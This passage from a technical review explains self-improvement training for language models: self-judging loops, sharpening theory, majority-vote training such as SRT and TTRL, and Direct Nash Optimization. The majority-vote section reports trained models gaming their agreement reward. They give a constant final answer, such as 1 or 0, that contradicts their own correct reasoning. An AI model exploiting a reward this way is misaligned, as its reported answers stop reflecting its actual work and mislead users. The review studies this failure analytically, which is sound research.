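With $\eta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them.

| Round | A | B (right) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | <0.01 |

B had a 30% chance of taking over without a judge, but it has no chance with this one. The loop also makes the right answer harder to find by drawing more samples. Ten samples include B 97% of the time at the start, but only about 15% of the time after three rounds.

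If A is right, the same update raises accuracy from 50% to 98%. The formula has no term for correctness, so the effect on accuracy depends on whether the model's initial most likely answer was right. A majority vote among the samples would also favour A, but an outside judge that ranked B higher would push the same update towards B.

A benchmark contains both cases. Suppose every question has this 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 split, with A right on 60% of the questions and B right on the rest. Average accuracy then rises from 42% to about 60% in three rounds, even though the model has almost stopped giving the right answer to 40% of the questions. The average improves as long as A is right on more than about 37% of the questions.

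Freezing the self-judge slows the drift but doesn't change its direction. If the starting model's log-probabilities supply the reward in every round, the exponent grows by 1 each round instead of doubling, and A reaches 0.87 after three rounds instead of two. A fixed judge that shares the student's errors still reinforces them, so an external judge has to stay fixed and also have different knowledge from the student.

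### Sharpening

Self-training can't create information that the model doesn't have. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it can still help, because a model can contain knowledge that is hard to get out by ordinary sampling. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer among all possible texts is computationally intractable in the worst case. Choosing the most likely word at each step can miss that answer, because a likely first word may lead only to unlikely sentences. Training can do this search in advance and store the result in the model.

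They call this sharpening, and define it for any reward the model itself produces, including grades it writes. Their theorems cover the log-probability reward from the example. A model is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if it gives the starting model's most probable answer a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. By round 3 the example meets this standard for $\delta = 0.05$, whether or not A is right. Greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable answer once its probability is above one half.

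How much sampling this takes depends on the coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the starting model's most probable answer to prompt $x$. In the example it is 2. For long texts it can be enormous, because an answer of 200 words that each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about one in 1.4 billion. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. Sampling many answers, keeping the most probable and fine-tuning on it comes close to this limit. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can avoid the dependence on coverage if the model class has a suitable structure, and accepting answers that are merely close to the most probable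 one also reduces the requirement considerably.

The theory is useful only if probable answers tend to be good ones. In tests on mathematics, logic and science questions, correct answers generally had higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. Picking the most probable of up to 50 samples beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but results varied when compared with greedy decoding. Llama-3.2-3B was sometimes too weak for its probabilities to reliably indicate which answers were good, and with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K the method favoured short answers that left out useful reasoning.

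Training on the selected answers also worked in the four cases tested, which were chosen because selection looked promising there. Relative to greedy decoding, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH but by less than 2% on GSM8K. In the same experiments, almost every model answered most questions correctly at least once in 50 tries, so a better judge could have selected correct answers that this method missed.

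### The generation-verification gap

The log-probability reward is only one possible judge. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much any judge can contribute before training begins. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of a student $f$, and let a judge $g$ filter or reweight its answers. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the reweighted answers minus the original accuracy:

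$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w_g]\big) - J(f)$$

where $w_g$ is the weight the judge gives each answer. In the A, B, C example the weight is the answer's own probability, so one round has a gap of +0.16 if A is right and −0.06 if B is right. On a single prompt, where $u$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a little algebra turns the gap into

$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_g, u)}{\mathbb{E}[w_g]}$$

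with averages over the student's answers. Judging helps when the weights rise with correctness. The covariance is zero if every sampled answer is right or every one is wrong, and in that case even a perfect judge contributes nothing. The relative gap divides each prompt's gap by the room left for improvement, since a student that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families before any instruction training, using 128 answers per question. On GSM8K, filtering by the models' written verdicts raised accuracy by less than a point for the smallest models and mostly by two to four points for the largest. The relative gap generally grew with pre-training compute, with some dips. That trend disappeared in two of the three instruction-tuned families they checked, so it may not apply to loops that start from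 such models.

They also had one model judge another. The gap grew as the judge became more capable and shrank as the student did, because a better student's errors are harder to detect. This is direct evidence for using a stronger outside judge. It also means each round should gain less than the last if the judge stays the same while the student improves.

When Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained repeatedly on answers they had approved themselves, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every size. Part of the early gain came from learning the answer format that the test required rather than from better reasoning, which is why the two smaller models improved by more than the gap allowed in the first round.

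As the example predicts, pass@k rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k, so the students were more often right at the first attempt but could solve fewer problems in many attempts. To find the cause, the researchers repeated the loop for the 7-billion-parameter student with judges that never changed. With an exact answer key, pass@k no longer fell at large k. With the 72-billion-parameter model as a fixed judge, it fell as before, because the student still converged on wrong answers that this judge accepted. At least in this experiment, accurate verdicts prevented the fall, and a stronger, fixed judge that made mistakes did not.

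### When judging is easier than answering

Even when checking an answer is easier in theory than producing one, a model needs to be able to check reliably to benefit from it. Generalised Sudoku is computationally hard to solve, but a solution is quick to check. When Song and colleagues tried 4-by-4 puzzles, only the largest models gained much from checking their own solutions. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing.

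On factual questions from Natural Questions, every Qwen-2 model had a gap below one point. The explanation in *Mind the Gap* is that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so asking it to check its answer adds almost no information.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, to models from four families at two sizes each. They tested recall and recognition separately as training went on. All the models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall dropped sharply and recognition declined more slowly.

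The two results are compatible because the experimenters in the second study supplied the candidate answers, whereas in a self-improvement loop the student has to write the right answer before approving it.

When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to a fact and continued training, the models began generating the new answer but often still recognized the old one as correct too. A self-judge in this state might approve outdated answers that the student would seldom give.

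They distinguish these factual gaps from computational ones, as in Sudoku, and aesthetic ones, where a model can prefer better writing than it can produce. Open-ended requests, such as the one for advice about Paris, combine all three, so a gap measured on arithmetic is a poor guide to how well a model will judge its own travel advice.

### What the guarantees for self-rewarding promise

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the sharpening analysis to many rounds, with the updated model supplying both the reward and the reference in each round. It shows that after a single round, in the worst case, the share of prompts on which the model still gives its top answer a probability of one half or less is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|/n}$. Here $n$ is the number of answer pairs in a round, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, and $\kappa_0$ is the starting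 model's coverage coefficient, which the paper calls by another name. A starting model that spreads its probability thinly can therefore fail to sharpen in one round.

After $T$ rounds the main guarantee, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

$$\Pr_x\!\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{S+I_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad S=\sqrt{1/c}, \qquad I_T=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{cn})^{T-1}}}$$

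The left-hand side is the share of prompts on which the final model is not yet confident in its own most probable answer, $y_T^*$. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its top two answers. The theorem assumes that both stay above zero, that the class of possible models contains each round's exact optimum, and that $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 10{,}000$ pairs, $\beta$ can be at most about 0.01. This is a tenth of the common setting and allows very large steps.

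"Works" therefore means that the model becomes confident. In the earlier example, the loop counts as working when A reaches 0.98, even though B is right. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". By contrast, the guarantees for Direct Nash Optimization concern an outside judge's preferences.

The paper's central claim is that the influence of a poor starting model, the term $I_T$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. That is true of the formula, but more rounds can at most halve the bound. Since $c$ also covers the starting model, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, so $I_T$ is never larger than $S$, the term that remains. $S$ is also very large for long answers. For the 200-word answer above, $c$ would be about one in 1.4 billion, and the guarantee would not be useful until each round had more than a billion pairs. The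 guarantee may describe short answers well, but it is weak evidence about loops that write whole paragraphs.

### Selection by a fixed reward

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the opposite case, where the standard of selection never changes. It models a website where users see $K$ generated images and keep one. A user picks an image with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the image's reward, and the next model trains only on the chosen images. If $K$ is large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by $e^{r}$ and rescales. This is the same update as in the example, except that a fixed reward replaces the model's own log-probability.

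The average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the starting model can reach. The variance measures how much the model's outputs still differ in reward. Selection uses up these differences, so the guaranteed gain also shrinks towards zero. This gives a reason for a stall that has nothing to do with errors by the judge.

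Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to outputs with the maximum reward. Suppose 30% of a model's answers about Paris recommend Notre-Dame, 20% recommend the Louvre, and the rest give worse advice. If the first two tie for the highest reward, the model ends up recommending Notre-Dame 60% of the time and the Louvre 40%. If Notre-Dame scores even slightly higher, the Louvre eventually disappears. The loop therefore removes all variety except among outputs that tie exactly for the highest reward, even when the reward is correct and never changes.

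The theorem describes the limit, and convergence can be slow. If the two recommendations differ in reward by 0.01, the odds in favor of the higher-reward one take about 70 rounds to double. The theorem also assumes that each model learns the selected distribution perfectly. With finite samples, the random losses that cause model collapse would eventually break the ties as well.

The theorem also shows an advantage of a fixed reward over a self-judge. Under a fixed reward, a rare answer can become the most probable if its reward is highest, whereas the log-probability loop always favours the most common answer. In both cases, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

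In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the researchers rewarded pictures that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, and after ten rounds the model produced almost nothing else. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence regardless of class. Because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, the mix of classes still became steadily more uneven.

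Mixing in real data prevents this. Suppose each round combines one part reference data with $\lambda$ parts selected output. If the selected share is below $1/K$, the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$, and the average of $e^{r}$ stays above its starting value. With $K = 4$ candidates and $\lambda = 0.2$, the bound is 0.92 nats. In the image experiment with $\lambda = 0.5$, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward rose before levelling off.

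The drawback is that the model never reaches the maximum reward. Every output keeps at least $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its reference probability, which is five-sixths when $\lambda = 0.2$. This lower bound preserves unusual good answers, but also any errors in the reference data.

### When models train on one another's outputs

These results concern a single model. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that each train on a mixture of real data, generated data and human-selected data, some of it from the other model. The pair settles at a stable point if the share of real data is high enough and the training loss satisfies fairly strong assumptions. At that point, giving one model more human-selected data can lower its score with the people whose preferences guided the selection. The extra data changes that model, which changes the other, whose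 outputs then push the first in another direction.

They illustrate this with a text model and an image model for which the direction of the selected data is helpful but the combined effect is negative. The algebra is correct, but with the numbers they chose, repeated training would move away from the stable point and never settle, because each pass through the two models multiplies part of any deviation by about −1.6.

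Their image experiment is better evidence. Selection favoured warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. Raising the selected share of the warm model's data from 50% to 60% improved its score when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the cool model. In a setting with a larger share from the cool model, the same change lowered the score.

In one test, two small language models, one for summarising articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, were each trained only on data from the other's task. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, while they improved on each other's inputs. Selection therefore had little effect on these models where it was wanted, but the experiment didn't reproduce the reversal.

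## Majority-vote training: agreement with itself as the reward

Rewarding the student for agreeing with the majority of its own answers works much like the log-probability reward, because the most likely answer usually wins the vote. In the example where answers A, B and C have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, A wins a vote of 32 samples about nine times in ten.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a training method for mathematics called Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). The student writes 32 solutions to a problem, and a program extracts the final answers. The most common answer becomes the label. Solutions that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The training step compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other 31, then makes above-average solutions more likely and below-average ones less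 likely.

Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions give 12 as the final answer. Compared with the average of the other 31 solutions, each of those 20 scores 0.39 higher and each of the rest scores 0.65 lower. Nobody checks whether 12 is right. After a batch of 16 problems, the updated student votes on the next batch, so the judge changes with every step. A run has hundreds of steps, while the earlier self-judging loops had two to five rounds.

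Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same reward but trains on the test questions themselves, since the method never needs the correct answers.

### Early gains

Shafayat and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, and compared training it on majority-vote answers with training it the same way on true answers. They used three training sets and tested on recent problems from two American competitions, AIME and AMC. With 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, or 919 from past AIME papers, the vote-trained model matched the peak accuracy of the model trained on true answers, within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of the final accuracy of the model trained on true answers. With all three sets, its peak accuracy was roughly double that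 of the starting model.

General-purpose models gained less, but majority voting again worked about as well as training on true answers. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with TTRL's reward and raised its MATH-500 score from 63.6% to 67.8%. Four methods that used true answers scored between 66.8% and 67.6%. The largest gap is five of the test's 500 problems, so these results are effectively tied.

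How closely the majority-vote reward tracks accuracy depends heavily on the starting model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems each. Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model kept its improvement under prolonged majority-vote training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose.

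They then tried to repair Llama before vote training. They continued pre-training the base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked solutions with correct final answers. Vote training then produced substantial gains. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone, without the reasoning that led to them, did not have this effect. Although the loop used no outside labels, its success depended on outside data that Llama had been trained on beforehand.

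### Constant-answer collapse

On DAPO, the vote-trained student's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Its reward and its divergence from the starting model jumped at about the same time. By step 1,200 it answered every problem with a few meaningless words or symbols followed by a final answer of 1. The student trained on true answers kept improving. Majority-vote training also ended in collapse when it ran for more than two passes through MATH, and when a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was trained on DAPO.

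The reward depends only on agreement, so a student that answers 1 to every problem earns the same reward as a student that solves every problem correctly. On hard problems, repeating one answer is much easier to learn than solving them. A student whose 32 solutions give many different answers earns little, and any habit that pushes them towards the same answer raises its reward.

Once all the solutions agree, each reward equals the average of the others, so the voting part of the training signal is zero. That leaves only the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which had a coefficient of just 0.001 in these runs.

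Rahman and colleagues observed a similar collapse in which the student's reasoning was still intact. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, where it improved for a while and then failed after about 500 steps. They print two of its solutions from step 846. One problem asks how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The student correctly works out 68.4 grams but gives 0 as its final answer. The other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction proportional to its speed, with constant $k$. The student correctly derives $\tau_0/k$ but again gives 0 as its final answer.

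Both solutions earned the full reward because all the other solutions to those problems also ended in 0. They would have earned nothing if graded against an answer key. The student could still solve the problems, but training had led it to give final answers that didn't follow from its reasoning, because the reward depended only on the final answers.

### Certainty without correctness

Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for a single problem. Let $y^*$ be the answer to which the student initially gives the highest probability. If training maximises the majority-vote reward, then

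$$\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) \to 1$$

whether or not $y^*$ is correct. This is sharpening, with a vote in place of the log-probability. The proof assumes very small training steps and a negligible penalty for leaving the starting model. It also assumes a "tabular" student, which stores a separate adjustable score for every answer to every problem, so that training on one problem has no effect on any other.

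Because of that last assumption, the proposition can't explain why a model would come to answer 1 to every problem. A tabular student would settle on the most common answer to each problem separately, such as 12 for one and 7 for another. Giving the same answer to everything requires a real network, in which all problems share the same parameters and a tendency learned on some of them spreads to the rest.

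### Attempts to prevent collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems with their true answers and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small sample was enough. This method does require true answers again, but only to decide when to stop.

In another experiment, the starting model voted once on every problem before training, and the student trained against these stored labels. The student performed about as well as SRT at its peak and didn't collapse. The stored votes contain no more knowledge than the student had at the beginning, and many must be wrong. But they differ from problem to problem and don't change as the student does, so answering 1 to everything no longer earns a high reward. Freezing a judge can therefore block this exploit even when the judge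 contains no more knowledge than the student, though it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

The third remedy was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. This needs no answer key, because choosing the problems by the size of the starting model's majority worked about as well as choosing them by true accuracy. The student made three passes through this subset without collapsing and performed about as well as a student trained with true answers on the whole set. The average reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left the student little to gain by exploiting the vote. Shafayat and colleagues caution that longer training could still cause a collapse.

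They saw no loss of accuracy when they trained and tested on the same 30 AIME 2024 problems. The student became unanimous on nearly every problem, after which it had almost nothing more to learn from the vote. They suspect that a large training set is more dangerous because it keeps supplying problems on which the student still disagrees with itself, and the student can reach agreement on all of them by always giving the same answer.

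Zhang and colleagues try to get more information from the reasoning. At each intermediate step of a solution, their method, CoVo, measures which of the sampled final answers the student assigns the highest probability. On MMLU, this was the answer the solution eventually reached at an average of 82% of steps in correct solutions and 24% in incorrect ones. CoVo rewards a high share of such steps and adds a bonus for unusual reasoning.

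CoVo's reward stayed more accurate during training than a plain vote did, but the gain in results was small. On MATH-500, CoVo brought the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 68.2%, two more problems solved than with TTRL. Its formula also doesn't exclude a constant answer. When all the solutions reach the same answer, no intermediate step can favour a different one, so every solution gets a perfect share. Only the bonus for unusual reasoning then discourages uniformity.

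### How wrong votes can cancel out

TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. If voting only made the student certain of the answers it already favoured, its accuracy could never have risen above that of its first vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites this result against the one-problem-at-a-time account and offers another explanation, which depends on the shared parameters that the tabular proof leaves out.

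Each training step updates the network with the sum of the gradients from a batch of problems. In most of the models that Wilson and colleagues measured, a problem's own gradient accounted for well under 1% of the change in the student's output on that problem, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch. A wrong label therefore has little influence on its own problem. Wrong labels do serious harm only if many of them push the network in the same direction.

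The argument can be made precise by comparing the summed update from votes with the one from true answers:

$$G_{\mathrm{vote}} = a\,G_{\mathrm{true}} + E$$

Here $E$ is the part of the vote update at right angles to the true one. The factor $a$ changes only the length of the step, while $E$ changes its direction. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of problems with a wrong vote and $B$ the number of problems in the batch. If one problem's error is typically about as large as its true gradient, the relative size $R$ of $E$ is given by

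$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_{e}}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_{\mathrm{true}}}$$

where $\rho_{e}$ measures how well the errors from different problems align with one another, and $\rho_{\mathrm{true}}$ does the same for the true gradients. Zero means that they have no common direction.

This example assumes that $\rho_{\mathrm{true}} = 0.02$, which is close to a measured value, and that 30% of the votes are wrong. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel while the true gradients accumulate, so $R$ falls from 0.22 for a batch of 256 problems to 0.04 for a batch of 10,000. If the errors align with one another as well as the true gradients do, $R$ is 0.35 for the smaller batch and stays above 0.3 at any batch size.

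To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed the gradients of individual solutions in five Qwen and Llama models, then combined them twice, once with votes as the reward and once with true answers. They compared the two updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. After correcting for the noise from using a limited number of problems, they found a cosine between 1.00 and 1.01 in every model. (The correction can push an estimate slightly above 1.) Errors from different problems were about as unrelated to each other as those from a random reward.

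They also damaged the true labels deliberately, to separate the number of errors from their pattern.

| Labels changed | Cosine, changed at random | Cosine, changed by a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The shared rule marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. When it changed about 30% of the labels, the update pointed slightly away from the true one, but changing the same number at random left the direction intact. This is the strongest evidence for the theory because the two cases differ only in which labels were wrong.

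Vote training also corrected answers on problems that the student never trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of 134 hard MATH-500 problems. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. About 4% of the initially correct majority answers became wrong.

Experiments by Rahman and colleagues partly support this. They replaced the true labels of some problems with the student's most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama deteriorated at 50%, and so did Qwen on graph puzzles. Qwen's tolerance of wrong labels is weaker support than it looks, because other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

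### The limits of cancellation

The close match between votes and true answers holds for single steps, and the main comparison excludes some of the hardest problems. It includes only problems that the student gets right some of the time, but not always, which were 164 of 256 for Qwen3-4B-Base. When every solution is wrong, an answer key gives no training signal because all the rewards are equal, but a vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. Adding the excluded problems raised $R$ from 0.43 to 0.75 in this batch. The corrected cosine stayed close to 1, so these extra errors also seem to cancel in larger batches, though a real training step uses a batch of limited size.

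Small differences between steps can also add up, and over nine steps the errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk would. After 20 steps, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answers on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. The accuracy of single answers rose by similar amounts, 24 points with voting and 26 with true answers. Voting therefore made the model much more likely to give its majority answer on the first attempt, but did far less to improve that answer.

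These runs lasted only 26 steps, too few to show whether a collapse like the one on DAPO would follow. A constant answer is the clearest case of a shared error, since it pushes every problem in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues' theory explains why such an error does so much damage, but not when unrelated errors will become shared. Errors can cancel out early in a run and the model can still collapse later, as may have happened in the DAPO run.

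The two teams disagree more directly about freezing the labels. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the student's solutions with the starting model's votes. These frozen labels were correct on 33% of problems, close to the 35% for the current student's votes, but they delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for current votes. By their figures, the frozen labels also turned the step about 25 degrees away from the true direction, compared with 14 for current votes. They conclude that labels should come from the current student, whereas Shafayat and colleagues found that frozen labels made training more stable with no clear loss of accuracy. Current votes may be better for a few dozen steps and frozen ones safer for hundreds, but neither team tested both over a long run with the same model.

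### When the model also writes the problems

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also does without human-written problems. It makes two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver trains on its own majority votes. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers agree with the majority, and falls as that share moves towards none or all. This keeps the problems near the limit of the Solver's ability, and they get harder as it improves.

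The labels become less reliable at the same time. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, 79% of the voted labels were correct in the first round and 63% in the third. The Challenger is rewarded for problems on which the Solver's answers disagree, which is the opposite of using easy problems, the remedy that delayed collapse on DAPO.

Wilson and colleagues argue that a label accuracy of 63% need not ruin training if the mistakes are independent. Independent mistakes are harder to ensure when one model writes all the problems, because it may repeat the same kinds of question and the Solver may misunderstand them in the same way. They therefore recommend fresh, varied problems, and they expect true answers to have the greatest advantage where one misconception affects many problems.

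## Direct Nash Optimization: GPT-4 as a fixed outside judge

Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research proposed in 2024 that one strong outside model should judge every round for open-ended requests, which allow neither voting nor an answer key. Their method, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), uses GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time. They expected a better judge to produce a better student. They also wanted to train on preferences that no scoring system can express, which are the subject of most of their theory.

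### Cyclic preferences

A reward model gives every answer a numerical score, so it always ranks answers in a consistent order. The majority preferences of a group may not form such an order. Suppose one user ranks Notre-Dame first, then the Louvre, then Versailles. A second ranks the Louvre first, then Versailles, then Notre-Dame, and a third ranks Versailles first, then Notre-Dame, then the Louvre. Each user is consistent, but two out of three prefer Notre-Dame to the Louvre, two prefer the Louvre to Versailles, and two prefer Versailles to Notre-Dame. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because Notre-Dame would need a higher score than itself.

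Training on a reward can give arbitrary results when preferences form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a population of three almost equally common types of people whose combined preferences do this. The student that scores highest under a reward model fitted to those preferences always gives the same answer, and a tiny change in the mix of people makes it switch completely to another. Munos and colleagues would prefer a student that gives each answer about a third of the time and changes only slightly when the population does.

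Whether cycles matter is less clear when GPT-4 is the judge. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4 Turbo compare three models' answers two at a time on the AlpacaEval instructions. Its verdicts were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, compared with 21% to 23% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Averaging the verdicts over all instructions and both orders of presentation left no cycle among 20 models. But inconsistency was most common between models of similar quality, so it may also be more common among several answers from one student.

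### A reward that depends on the competition

DNO replaces the fixed score with a win rate. Let $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ be the probability that the oracle prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. The reward for $y$ in round $t$ is its average chance of beating an answer from the current student, $\pi_t$:

$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big], \qquad \pi_{t+1}^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r_t(x,y)/\eta\big)$$

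The update has the same form as in the self-judging loop, with the oracle's win rate in place of the student's own log-probability. Take the question with answers A, B and C again, where the student starts at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and B is right. Suppose the oracle prefers B to either of the others with probability 0.9, and A to C with probability 0.6. An answer has an even chance against itself, so B's reward in the first round is

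$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.78$$

The rewards for A and C are 0.40 and 0.33. With $\eta = 1$, the update multiplies each probability by $e$ to the power of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

| Round | A | B (right) | C | B when the student judged itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
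| 3 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The student initially favoured A, but B becomes the most likely answer in the second round. This loop moves more slowly than the self-judging one because a win rate cannot exceed 1, while log-probabilities can be any distance apart. A smaller $\eta$ allows larger steps. With $\eta = 0.1$, a single round raises B's probability to 0.96.

Although the oracle doesn't change, B's reward also falls, from 0.78 to 0.74 and then 0.70, because B is increasingly compared with itself.

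### The guarantee and its conditions

The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, where no player in a game can gain by changing strategy alone. Two players each choose a student, and the oracle decides whose answers are better. At equilibrium, both choose a student that no other student beats more than half the time. In the example, this student always answers B. If the oracle's preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium student mixes its answers. For a perfectly balanced cycle of three, it gives each answer a third of the time.

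Each exact update improves on the previous student by an amount that has a simple lower bound. Write $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi_t)$ for the share of comparisons that a student $\pi$ wins against the current one. The ideal next student $\pi_{t+1}^{*}$ is the one that maximises

$$\ell_t(\pi) = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

A student that stays the same wins half the comparisons and has zero divergence, so its value is exactly 0.5. The maximum can't be lower than that, which means

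$$\mathcal{P}(\pi_{t+1}^{*} \succ \pi_t) \;\ge\; 0.5 + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}^{*} \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

In the first round of the example, the updated student wins 53.7% of comparisons with its predecessor, and the bound promises at least 51.9%.

The derivation requires that the judge stay the same while it compares the two students, and that its verdict not depend on the order of the answers. The judge doesn't have to be strong or independent of the student, so a frozen copy of the starting student would meet these conditions as well as GPT-4 does. The derivation therefore supports keeping the judge fixed, but the case for choosing GPT-4 depends on how often its preferences are right.

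Training also has to come close to the ideal update. Rosset and colleagues prove that the average squared distance between the trained student and the ideal one shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training pairs. They measure distance by total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two models give to any set of answers. This error lowers the win rate by at most its own size, so improvement is certain only while the error is smaller than $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which is under two percentage points in the example. They assume that training can produce the ideal student, and their bound is useful only if the training pairs cover the kinds of answers the new student will give, which is a reason to sample from the current student.

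Even with perfect updates, beating the previous student doesn't guarantee progress over several rounds. Suppose the oracle has the cyclic preferences of the three users, but picks the preferred answer in each pair with probability 0.9. The starting student recommends Notre-Dame 80% of the time, and $\eta = 0.1$.

| Round | Notre-Dame | Versailles | Louvre | Win rate against previous student | Win rate against starting student |
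|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | <0.01 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | <0.01 | 63% | 78% |
| 3 | <0.01 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 57% | 69% |
| 4 | <0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 80% | 27% |

Every student beats the one before it, but the fourth loses badly to the original. More rounds don't help, because in a balanced cycle each exact update moves the student further from the equilibrium. The KL divergence from the equilibrium to the student grows by $\log Z_t - 1/(2\eta)$, which is never negative. Here $Z_t$ is the constant that rescales the probabilities.

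Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the average of all the students approaches the equilibrium. This average is a system that picks one round's student at random for each answer. They also show that one student competing with itself is enough, because the game is symmetric and two players who start alike would make identical updates. Their algorithm, SPO, rewards each sample by the share of other samples it beats, and they tested it on simulated control tasks.

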